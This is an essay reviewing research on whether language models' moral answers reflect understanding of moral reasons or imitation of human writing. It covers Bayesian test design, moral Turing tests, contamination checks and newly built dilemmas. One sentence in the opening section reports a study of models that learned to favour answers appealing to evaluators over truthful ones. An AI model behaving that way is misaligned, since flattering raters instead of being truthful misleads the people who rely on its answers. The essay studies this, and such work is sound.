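# Tests to tell moral understanding from imitation in language models

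## What is disputed: understanding versus imitation in moral answers

People often think well of large language models' answers to moral questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which readers found a model's moral advice as good as a professional ethicist's, or better, and participants in *A moral Turing test* showed no overall preference for justifications written by humans. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what produces these answers. According to the understanding hypothesis, models track moral reasons, meaning the facts that make an act right or wrong. The imitation hypothesis is that they reproduce patterns in what people have written about morality, without responding to those reasons. Skeptics favour the imitation hypothesis for current models and proponents favour the understanding hypothesis, but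 most people on both sides have reservations.

Even an easy case shows how hard it is to tell understanding from imitation. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party (an example from UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham). Suppose a man tells a model that he claimed to be working late when he was planning his wife's birthday party, and asks whether he did wrong. The model replies that he did not, because the deception will last a few days, he will reveal it himself, and his wife will almost certainly be glad of it. It adds that the same lie would be wrong if he were hiding an affair.

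This answer about lying to keep a surprise party secret is a good one. A proponent can point out that it identifies the features that excuse the lie and recognises what would change without them. A skeptic can reply that the surprise party is a stock exception in discussions of lying, that many people have written down these same considerations, and that a system built to continue text plausibly would produce them whether or not they affected its verdict. Both are right. We would expect this answer whether the model understands or imitates, so it doesn't favour either hypothesis.

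The skeptic's reply rests on two facts about training, which Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) describe in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of mostly human-written text. They then adjust it with feedback, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass rule-based checks. The feedback matters as much to the skeptic's reply as the prediction does, because it can teach a model to please human evaluators. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) describes models that came to favour answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones.

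### Performance, competence and understanding

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers by any means, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The model in the example performed well, but it is competent only if the facts about the party led it to its verdict, and the text of its answer does not show whether they did.

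May and co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, argue that competence matters even when a system's answers are good, because it is probably the best evidence that the system will keep performing well at scale, for instance if a hospital wanted its help allocating organs. A system that responds to the right considerations should cope when they appear in an unusual combination, but good past performance alone doesn't assure this.

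*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a system could do without grasping why the principles hold. The philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-author of that paper, has since defined a broader "normative competence" as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He divides it into an analytical part, knowing which reasons support which actions, and a practical part, being disposed to act accordingly. Researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a model is "competent". The dispute between the understanding and imitation hypotheses concerns competence as May defines it, with the word "because" in the definition.

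Moral understanding is grasping why something is right or wrong, and philosophers were interested in it long before chatbots. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, examined why there seems to be something odd about taking moral views purely on another person's word. One explanation is that people should try to gain and use moral understanding of their own. Someone who hears from a reliable friend that an act was wrong may know that it was wrong and have no idea why. Hills spells out what such a person lacks as a set of abilities. Applied to the party, a person who understands why the lie was harmless can:

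- follow someone else's explanation of why it was harmless;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude that it was harmless on learning the reasons;
- draw the right conclusion from similar reasons in a similar but not identical case, such as colleagues hiding a farewell gift;
- supply the right reasons on learning only that the lie was harmless;
- supply the right reasons for the similar case too.

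Other philosophers find the list too narrow. Some think it neglects first-hand experience, and some point out that a person can explain well why an act is wrong and still not see how that should affect what they do next.

Hills's list is useful for experiments because a tester can ask for every item in writing, but the items are not equally informative. Any current chatbot can easily follow an explanation and restate it, and "in your own words" is hard to interpret for a system that learned all its phrases from other people. The abilities that concern similar cases are more informative, since a system with only stored answers would have none for a new case. Even so, a model could give the right reasons every time but reach its verdicts by some other route, in which case it would pass all of Hills's tests and still lack competence in May's sense.

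*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, shows that whether passing these tests would amount to understanding, or only be a sign of it, depends on which account of understanding one accepts. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, while on model-based accounts it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of a problem depend on one another. Some people also require that the ability came about through the right kind of contact with its subject, or that the system feels something.

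Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance as ½ × *g* × *t*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance while the measurements reflect it. A researcher who equates understanding with test scores must say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Most people will want to say that EQUATION does. A model-based account allows this because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account also allows it if the test includes a time missing from the table. For example, if the table has rows only for whole seconds and the programs are given 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 31 metres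 and LOOK-UP returns nothing.

Testing a system from the outside gives direct evidence of its abilities but only indirect evidence of its inner workings. It reveals little about the system's history, which its developers may know, and doesn't settle questions about experience, for which no widely accepted measure exists.

### Three things people mean by imitation

"Imitation" covers at least three different accusations, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

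The simplest form of imitation is recall. The dilemma, or a close variant, appeared in the model's training text, and the model returns the answer given there. Researchers call the presence of such items in training text contamination. May suspects that it is widespread, since models have in effect memorised the moral test questions that experts wrote for humans, along with the published commentary on them. Recall works like LOOK-UP, so it should fail on new questions. Hussain and colleagues fairly object that people who dismiss models as memorisers often fail to show how much a given model relies on memory, or to acknowledge that humans also rely on memory for tasks that look like reasoning.

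Reliance on surface wording is subtler. The model has no stored answer, but it responds to the phrasing or format of the question rather than to the situation described. May and co-authors cite a case in which models gave substantially different answers to identical questions, some of them directly opposite, depending on whether the prompt asked for a brief open reply or offered multiple choice. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews similar findings for the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how mature a person's moral reasoning is. Models' high scores fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt, so the scores did not measure a settled grasp of moral principle. There is again a fairly clear remedy, at least in principle, which is to reword the question without changing the situation and see whether the model's verdict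 stays the same.

The most important objection is that a model may only be simulating moral understanding. A model that has learned how thoughtful moral people generally talk can respond to a new dilemma, in any wording, with what such a person would probably say, including the reasons. Novel or reworded cases will not expose the simulation, because the model does not rely on stored cases. A skeptic who holds this view already expects nearly every success that a proponent would count as a sign of understanding.

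Calling a model's moral answers simulation does not seem to settle the dispute, because the better the simulation, the less clear it is what the skeptic is denying. Hussain and colleagues point out that a simple training objective need not produce a simple system: evolution "trained" humans only for reproductive success, and nobody infers that humans merely produce children. The researchers also note that a model could predict its training text better if it learned to represent the aims of the people who wrote it. The same goes for moral reasons. People who write sensibly about lies and parties are responding to features of the situation, and a system that can predict what they would say about any new situation must register those features somehow.

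A skeptic can argue that even a perfect simulation of moral understanding would not be understanding, because the model has the wrong history or has no experiences. This is a respectable philosophical position, but behavioural tests cannot settle it, so a skeptic who adopts it should stop citing models' mistakes as evidence. A skeptic can instead argue that a simulator tracks what people say about moral reasons rather than the reasons themselves, and look for cases where the two differ.

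*Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites work by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models offered moral justifications to match whatever political identity the prompt suggested. The facts that make an act wrong do not vary with the politics of the person asking, so shifting reasons look like imitation. This evidence is not decisive, because a person who understands morality can also write a speech for the other side if the request seems to call for it. Consistent answers are also weak evidence of understanding, since feedback may simply train the model to play one decent character all the time.

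Examining a model's internal activity does not necessarily distinguish moral understanding from imitation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes six linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in that activity. Each probe covered one category in a standard psychological theory of morality (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The six did not merge into a single "moral" signal, but they were not separate from one another either, and moral dilemmas had internal patterns of their own, only partly composed from the categories in conflict. This structure counts against the crudest accounts of imitation. However, the paper concludes that it reflects the statistics of the training text, and a good simulator of moral writing would have the same structure.

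### Who holds what

May does not believe that current systems have moral competence. Asked about later ones, he said that "future AI systems might" and added, "That's why we need to test for it." The paper behind this view, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues, 2026), describes a "facsimile problem", in which models may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. It calls for tests designed to expose imitation and tests designed to confirm competence. It also objects to existing talk of models' "moral expertise", because nobody has a test for the capacity that the phrase presumes.

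On the skeptical side, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that models acquire the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning through training on feedback, without the development that normally lies behind it. They call this "moral ventriloquism". Their evidence is that 13 models, large and small, almost uniformly gave answers that resembled those of the most advanced reasoners on a scale of human moral development. They also write that behavioural evaluation alone cannot answer whether models possess genuine moral reasoning. Their argument has a gap, because a machine might come to respond to moral reasons without passing through the stages that a child does. The absence of those stages is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

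In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coined "linguistic pareidolia" for the habit of perceiving a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They likewise say explicitly that this habit does not make every attribution of a mental capacity to a machine mistaken. These skeptics share a view about the burden of proof, but none of them has shown that models lack moral understanding.

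Lazar comes closest to arguing that models have moral understanding. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) he describes today's systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Part of his case rests on MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. The best models satisfied only about 60–70% of the criteria, but nobody had measured how humans would score. Lazar and a colleague therefore asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. Agreement between models and experts reached as high as 89% under the benchmark's own scoring method, and some of the remaining gap came from ambiguities in the human criteria.

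This is good evidence that the low scores understated the models' abilities, but it is evidence about performance, so a skeptic who thinks the models only simulate understanding can accept all of it. Lazar concedes much of the skeptic's point. He says that his work so far has dealt mostly with the analytical side of competence, that current models easily generate ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem, and that whether they act for the right reasons is an open question. He and May disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Lazar thinks consistently excellent reasoning about cases already counts for a lot, while May thinks it counts for little until someone has ruled out imitation.

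Existing studies are poorly suited to settling this dispute. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one test the models' verdicts, and 52 (75%) grade those verdicts against a reference answer, often the judgments of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most hard moral questions, so there is no single answer to match. This grading is an even bigger problem for the dispute over imitation, because a simulator would be good at agreeing with what people typically say. Sixty-six of the papers use static sets of cases, which can leak into training text. Nearly all the papers also give the model a tidy story containing little except the morally relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to pick those facts out for itself, a skill called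 moral sensitivity.

Of the 69 papers, 33 had models justify their verdicts, and 27 graded the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues think a justification is worth having only if it states considerations that the speaker would treat as equally binding in similar situations. None of the papers investigated whether models reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave.

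## When a test result can decide between the two

The answer about the surprise party favoured neither hypothesis because both predicted it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. Take the odds that a model's moral answers come from understanding and not imitation. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the understanding hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the imitation hypothesis is true:

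new odds = old odds × P(result | understanding) ÷ P(result | imitation)

If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however impressive the result looks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone gives the understanding and imitation hypotheses a 50% chance each. An easy test asks a model to explain why some familiar wrong is wrong. A model that understands would pass with probability 0.9, and a model that imitates would pass with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so a pass raises the probability of understanding only from 50% to about 53%.

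Now suppose researchers find a test that is hard to fake. A model that understands still passes with probability 0.9, but an imitator passes with probability only 0.2. A pass now has a ratio of 4.5 and raises belief that the model understands to about 82%. A fail has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125, and lowers that belief to about 11%. In a table of scores, a pass on this test would look the same as a pass on one that is easy to fake.

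This works even if people don't start at even odds. A skeptic who gave the understanding hypothesis 10% would move to about 33% after a pass on the hard-to-fake test, and a proponent who gave it 90% would move to about 98%. They would still disagree, but more tests like this one would bring them closer together. Bayes' rule can't resolve a disagreement about the ratio itself. A skeptic who thinks an imitator would pass the supposedly hard-to-fake test four times in five would be right to move very little. Most arguments about whether an experiment shows moral understanding are about how well an imitator would have done.

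### The moral Turing test

In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Judges read moral answers from a person and a machine, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. A machine could fail this test by giving morally better answers than the person, so Allen and his colleagues added a comparative version. In that version, judges say whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

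Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions on OpenAI's GPT-4. They recruited 299 US adults, chosen to be representative, and analysed responses from the 286 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. The selection favoured the human passages, because the researchers picked the best student answers from a pool of 68 people but used GPT-4's first answers.

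Participants first compared the passages on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine was involved. They preferred GPT-4's on seven, including virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and intelligence. There was no significant difference on compassion, emotion or bias. Only seven people guessed unprompted that some of the passages came from an AI. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Between 58% and 82% chose correctly, depending on the pair. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version of the test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that it failed partly because its answers were better.

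A stronger human comparison made little difference. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 online raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the study used 50 dilemmas and that raters saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people skimming an answer may reject one that Appiah had thought about for a long time. This is a fair worry about crowds, but ethics experts did not prefer Appiah either. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*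 (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 11 academics and clergy compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's without knowing the source, and preferred GPT-4's in 55.5% of comparisons. With so few experts, this is indistinguishable from an even split.

The identification half of the test has produced odder results. For *A moral Turing test*, Basile Garcia and two co-authors collected yes-or-no verdicts and written justifications on 60 scenarios from people and from two models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Another 230 participants then judged who had written what. Their accuracy was above chance, at 64% for the older model and 71% for the newer one, so the more advanced model was easier to spot. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and contain some typos, accuracy fell below 60%, which suggests that a model's score on this half of the test has little to do with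 morality.

Training rewards answers that human raters like, so a system with no grasp of moral reasons should still write moral prose that they like. The comparative test measures nearly the same thing, so an imitator would pass about as often as a model that understands, and the likelihood ratio for a pass is close to 1. In Meincke and colleagues' study the imitation was deliberate. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that style would not distract the raters, and Christian Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Failing the identification test is equally uninformative, since understanding morality doesn't require a system to make typos or write in the first person.

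There is also a dispute about whether the ratings reflect moral quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a later reply to the GPT-4 study in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, attributes the model's advantage to its style. This matters a lot for anyone deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice, but less for telling understanding from imitation. Even if GPT-4's reasons really were better than the students', a skeptic would answer that the training text also contains better reasons. Aharoni and colleagues make the related point that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral offences from breaches of convention, and few of us would take this as proof of moral understanding.

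Newer models should do even better on blind ratings, and it wouldn't help. They are better writers, which both hypotheses allow.

### What a deciding test needs

A test result can decide between understanding and imitation only if it is much more probable under one than the other, and both sides must be able to estimate the two probabilities before they see the result. A test has to meet several conditions to satisfy these requirements, and the moral Turing test fails most of them.

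The imitation hypothesis has to be specific enough to fail. Suppose a skeptic won't say how likely an imitator is to pass, and we represent this as a probability of 0.5. Even if a model that understands is certain to pass, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and a pass raises an undecided person's confidence that the model understands to at most 67%. If the skeptic explains every pass afterwards as good imitation, the probability is in effect 1 and no pass can count as evidence of understanding. Skeptics can avoid this by saying which kind of imitation they mean, since recall and reliance on surface wording each predict particular failures. This is harder for a skeptic who thinks that models simulate a thoughtful person, who needs to name something the simulator would get wrong. Proponents have to be specific too, because if they blame every failure on a bad prompt, the understanding hypothesis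 can't fail either.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal workings of 14 models on prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". All 14 have components that shift the answer. But such a component could be responding to the moral content, to the request for a verdict of any kind, or just to cue words, and ordinary moral prompts contain all three. The researchers therefore wrote control prompts that ask for a verdict on matters with hardly any moral content. Annotators rated the moral content of the prompts from 0 to 3, and the controls averaged 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the moral prompts. A component that deals specifically with morality should respond to the moral prompts and not to the controls, so the controls make it possible to disprove the claim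 that a model has one.

Elicitation also has to be fair, meaning that the prompt and format must let a model show an ability it has. The RIET Lab built a small benchmark to check whether models can apply a moral principle to a situation, and twelve frontier models scored poorly. Its follow-up experiments suggested that a large share of the shortfall came from the output format and the way the benchmark framed the task. If a confusing format made a model that understands fail the hard-to-fake test half the time, a fail would lower belief that a model understands from 50% to only about 38%, compared with 11% under a fair format. A prompt can also give too much help. If it lists the considerations to weigh, it has done the difficult part of the task, and an imitator can do the rest.

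Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test material, raises the chance that an imitator passes, so researchers have to rule it out. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the dilemmas in Dillion's study may have appeared before the cutoff date of GPT-4o's training data, which could have included Appiah's answers or readers' arguments about them. Meincke and colleagues' own study used only columns published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and the model still did as well as Appiah. It can't have done so by recalling those columns, but it could have done so by simulation. A test therefore needs uncontaminated questions to decide between understanding and imitation, but they aren't enough on their own.

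People have to do the same task as the models, because humans are the only group that nearly everyone agrees includes some who understand morality. Their pass rate is therefore the best available estimate of how often a system that understands would pass. If thoughtful adults pass a test only 60% of the time, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model lacks understanding. The baseline can also reverse the apparent result. Kilov and colleagues found that models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard, tidy vignettes, but when the morally relevant facts were buried among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than humans at picking them out. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported low scores without a human baseline, which is partly why those scores are disputed.

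*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions on a model's judgments, without a human baseline. This is an advantage because human moral judgments are often poor. But someone still has to show that systems with moral competence meet the conditions and that systems without it tend not to, and it is hard to see how to do this without studying people.

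Finally, the test must separate weak models from strong ones. Weak models provide a baseline for imitation, as people do for understanding. If both sides agree that a small, old model doesn't understand morality, its pass rate is a rough estimate of what imitation alone can achieve. Kasat and colleagues found that large and small models alike sounded like the most advanced human reasoners, which suggests that sounding advanced takes little ability. A gap between weak and strong models is encouraging, but larger models are also better imitators, which could explain the gap. The small model's pass rate is therefore a minimum for what a large imitator could achieve.

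### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and repeated tests

Even in a well-designed test, one result can be much more informative than the other. Some tests check for something a system must have to be morally competent. Transitivity is a plausible example, since anyone who judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, should judge A worse than C. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent model passes such a test with probability 0.98 and an imitator passes with probability 0.8. For someone who starts out undecided, a pass raises the probability that the model is competent from 50% to 55%, while a fail lowers it to about 9%. Passing a consistency check is therefore usually only weak evidence of moral competence.

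A test of a sufficient condition has the opposite pattern. It checks for something that only a competent system could do, though many competent systems might fail it. Suppose a competent model succeeds with probability 0.3 and an imitator with probability 0.02. If we start out 50% confident that a model is competent, a success raises our confidence to about 94%, while a failure lowers it only to about 42%. Nobody has a strictly sufficient behavioural test for moral competence, and there may never be one, because a good enough simulation could produce any given answer. The realistic aim is a test that an imitator would very probably fail.

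People often try to make up for weak tests by running many of them. This works if the tests are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Ten independent passes with a ratio of 1.125 each would give a combined ratio of about 3.2 and raise belief from 50% to about 76%, whereas a single pass would raise it only to about 53%.

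Tests of moral answers are rarely independent. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, people rated passages on ten qualities, and a person who found a passage more trustworthy also tended to find it fairer and more intelligent. The ratings moved together closely enough (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of such agreement, was 0.824) that the researchers averaged them into a single score, as they had planned to do above 0.80. Together, the ten ratings give little more evidence that GPT-4 reasons well than one rating would, so belief should stay much nearer to 53% than to 76%.

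The same applies to separate benchmarks. Most of them grade verdicts on similar cases in a similar way, so a fluent imitator that does well on one will do well on most of the others. Suppose a model has passed the hard-to-fake test, which puts belief that it understands at 82%, and researchers then give it another test built in the same way. If an imitator that passed the first test would pass the second with probability 0.9, and a model that understands would do so with probability 0.95, another pass raises that belief only to about 83%. A new test adds much more if imitators that passed the previous one would probably fail it.

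## Dilemmas the model has not met in training

May and his co-authors want tests built from new questions, because recall should fail on a dilemma that nobody has written about. According to UAB Reporter, they also want the tests to be adversarial, meaning designed to defeat a model's ability to guess what people want to hear. The main difficulty is deciding which questions count as new.

### Three levels of novelty

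A tester could retell the story of the husband who lied about working late while he planned a surprise party, changing the wording but not the moral situation. A tester could also add that the wife has begged him never to surprise her, and that he asked their eight-year-old to back up the lie. People have written plenty about surprise parties, ignored requests and children drawn into lies, but probably little about all three together, so this is a new combination of known considerations. Finally, a tester could add a new kind of fact. Suppose that after the model's training ended, a company began selling a watch that buzzes when someone nearby sounds untruthful, and the husband secretly switched off his wife's. The tester has to describe the watch in the prompt because the model can't have read about it.

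Once the prompt explains what the watch does, the case is another new combination of familiar considerations, such as trust and tampering with other people's property. A fact is new in a more demanding sense only when it makes people unsure how an old consideration applies. For example, if a machine could duplicate a person, it would be unclear whether the duplicate had to keep the original's promises. Philosophers and novelists raised that question decades ago, which suggests how hard it is to write a dilemma that the training text doesn't already cover.

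The understanding hypothesis and the different versions of the imitation hypothesis predict roughly the following:

| What is new | A model that understands | A model that recalls answers or relies on wording | A model that simulates a thoughtful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Scores as before | Scores lower | Scores as before |
| The combination of considerations | Does a little worse, as people do | Gives the answer to the nearest familiar case | Does a little worse |
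| The kind of fact | Reasons from the description in the prompt | Treats the fact as something familiar | Unclear, so the skeptic has to commit in advance |

A skeptic who thinks that models simulate thoughtful people can therefore be proved right only by tests that involve a new kind of fact. There is a little evidence from such tests. *moru a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* reports scores for ten models, led by GPT-5.2 at 84.4%, and all ten were weak on the "Novel Entity Precaution" measure. But they were also weak on intellectual humility and on judging from evidence what capacities a being has, so the problem may be general overconfidence rather than novelty.

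### How researchers make an unseen dilemma

A writer who starts with a story tends to borrow one, so it helps to choose the moral structure first. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, started with a diagram of causes and effects that could vary in three ways. The harm was either a means to the good outcome or a side effect, and either avoidable or bound to happen anyway. The person in the story either caused it or failed to prevent it. These choices give eight versions of every story, and GPT-4 wrote the details. In one story Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, which will deprive residents of it for a while. In the versions where the harm is bound to happen, a city mandate would close the park anyway. Fifty stories made 400 test items.

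The researchers then had 80 people rate the harms and benefits to check that they were reasonably balanced. Another 100 people judged 80 of the items, as did GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. People found a harm slightly less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, and less permissible when it was avoidable. Both models showed the same pattern. Whether someone caused the harm or merely allowed it made no clear difference.

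This was an advance on small sets of handwritten vignettes, but it is weak evidence of understanding. Although the text was new, the distinction between means and side effects is among the most discussed in moral philosophy, so a model that only imitates should reproduce the pattern too. Another result is awkward for those who think GPT-4 understands the distinction. Its ratings responded to the distinction, but it couldn't reliably write a pair of stories that differed in it, so the researchers had to generate the two versions separately.

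Newer models can produce far more combinations. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 propose 52 moral themes and paired themes from different moral categories. GPT-5.4 turned the pairs and single themes into 4,532 vignettes, set among friends and family, at work, in society at large or among outsiders. The researchers wanted the clearest examples, so they scored the vignettes with a dictionary of words' moral associations and kept 1,000, favouring those with the highest scores. They then tested whether eight current models would pick out the same moral features after irrelevant noise was added, and the models mostly did. This selection method suited that test, but it is a poor way to find unfamiliar cases, since the clearest examples of a moral theme are likely to be the most conventional.

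A tester who wants a true dilemma should also check that there is no easy way out. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) does this with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Call the facts of the case *P* and the two duties *D*₁ and *D*₂. The case passes if *P* is compatible with each duty alone but not with both at once. Suppose the wife asks her husband where he was. He can tell her the truth or keep the party secret, but not both. A real husband might say "I'd rather not tell you", and the solver would catch this only if someone had included it in *P*. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. A language model translated the stories into logic, so a translation error could make the check wrong. The stories also came from four classic books, which models have very probably read, so even a genuine conflict may be familiar to them.

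### Checking whether the model has seen it

Researchers can search for a dilemma in a model's training text, or on the web if the developer hasn't published that text. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of all the questions, but six of the nine in philosophy. They treat these figures as a lower bound because a search for matching words misses the same ideas in different words.

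They also tested memory directly, by hiding one of the wrong options in a question and asking the model to write it. On average, the six models reproduced the hidden option exactly 14.2% of the time. This suggests memorisation, though some options are easy to guess. In MMLU's moral scenarios, the four options are the four ways of labelling two short stories "wrong" or "not wrong", so anyone who sees three can supply the fourth. The researchers' headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is less convincing because it includes questions where the model filled in a missing word, which a good reader can often do from context.

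Another approach is to remove dilemmas the model recognises. The dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from that forum. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never flagged. This filter is strict, but a model can recognise a forum's style without having been trained on a particular post, and it can fail to identify the source of a post it was trained on.

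A simpler method is to use only dilemmas written after the training cutoff, as Meincke and colleagues did with Appiah's columns. The model can't have read these texts in training, but it may have read about the same problems, because people write to advice columnists about similar things every year. The next model's training data may also include the texts, and a model that can search the web may find them during the test.

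The most informative check compares a model's scores on published and new dilemmas of equal difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% on the published dilemmas and 70% on the new ones. If people who have seen neither set score 80% on both, the sets are equally hard and familiarity probably explains the model's 20-point gap. If people score 80% on the published set and 65% on the new one, the new set is harder, and familiarity might explain only about 5 points of the gap.

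A fall in accuracy on reworded questions is hard to interpret unless people are tested too. When Reddy M and Karmakar reworded MMLU questions to describe things indirectly, the models' accuracy on moral scenarios fell from 61.5% to 41.6%, but nobody checked whether people found the reworded questions harder. GPT-4o did the rewording, and it was the only one of the six models whose overall accuracy didn't fall. There were only about 17 moral questions, and the averages by model and by subject don't agree. The fall is some evidence that these older models rely on surface wording, but I would not trust its size.

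### A father donates sperm to his son

Haas and colleagues give the example of an infertile man whose father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. According to Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the case makes a good test because it is unlikely to appear in training data and because it resembles incest on the surface but has different ethical implications. UAB Reporter's summary, in which a father becomes his own half-brother, gets the family tree slightly wrong. The husband becomes the half-brother of the child he is raising, because they have the same genetic father.

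If a model answered by resemblance, words for family members near words for conception would lead it to bring up incest, the taboo against it and the risk of birth defects from inbreeding. It would probably call the plan wrong. Hardly any of this applies, because the wife and her father-in-law don't have sex and aren't blood relatives, so the child faces no added risk from inbreeding.

An answer based on reasons would take this into account and address the problems that the arrangement does raise. The father may have money or authority that makes it hard for the couple to refuse him. The couple have to decide whether and when to tell the child. The father may later expect to be more than a grandfather. The plan also has an advantage over a stranger's donation, since the child will be genetically related to the husband. A good answer would also include what would change the verdict, such as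 the donor being related to the wife.

*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of the case. In one, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with explicit consent and full disclosure. The genetic result is the same, so a system that reacts only to the family relationship would condemn both. However, an imitator could approve the clinic version just by noticing favourable words like "licensed" and "consent". A better version would say that all three signed forms after two meetings with a counsellor, and leave the model to work out that they consented.

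A model has failed on a closely related case. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, tested eight models in mid-2025 on 986 questions about reproductive ethics. One question described an infertile couple who wanted sperm from the wife's brother. The egg and sperm would come from siblings, so here the genetic problem is real. One of the best-performing models missed it and encouraged the couple. I suspect it matched the request to a more familiar one, a donation from the husband's brother, which doesn't raise this problem. Working out who is related to whom doesn't require lived experience or moral feeling, though Xu and colleagues suggest that such errors come from a lack of both.

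This is one answer from one model, so it is weak evidence about models in general. It suggests a better test, which is to ask the same model about both donations. A system that responds to reasons should object much more strongly to the donation from the wife's brother, while one that only reacts to relatives donating sperm will tend to judge the two alike, or even object more to the other one.

The father's donation may already have been familiar to models when Haas and colleagues proposed it, because fertility specialists had published guidance on donation between relatives. It certainly is now, since a journal, news sites and a university course have discussed it. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* has a similar problem. It tests GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless but taboo acts, and psychologists have been writing about the act in its title since the 1990s.

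### Famous dilemmas with one fact changed

A tester can also change a dilemma that is common in training text so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which sends it down a track where it will kill one. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all called pulling the lever permissible on utilitarian grounds and rated their confidence 5 out of 5. If the five people are already dead, pulling the lever would kill someone to protect corpses. A model that still recommends it is not responding to the number of lives at stake.

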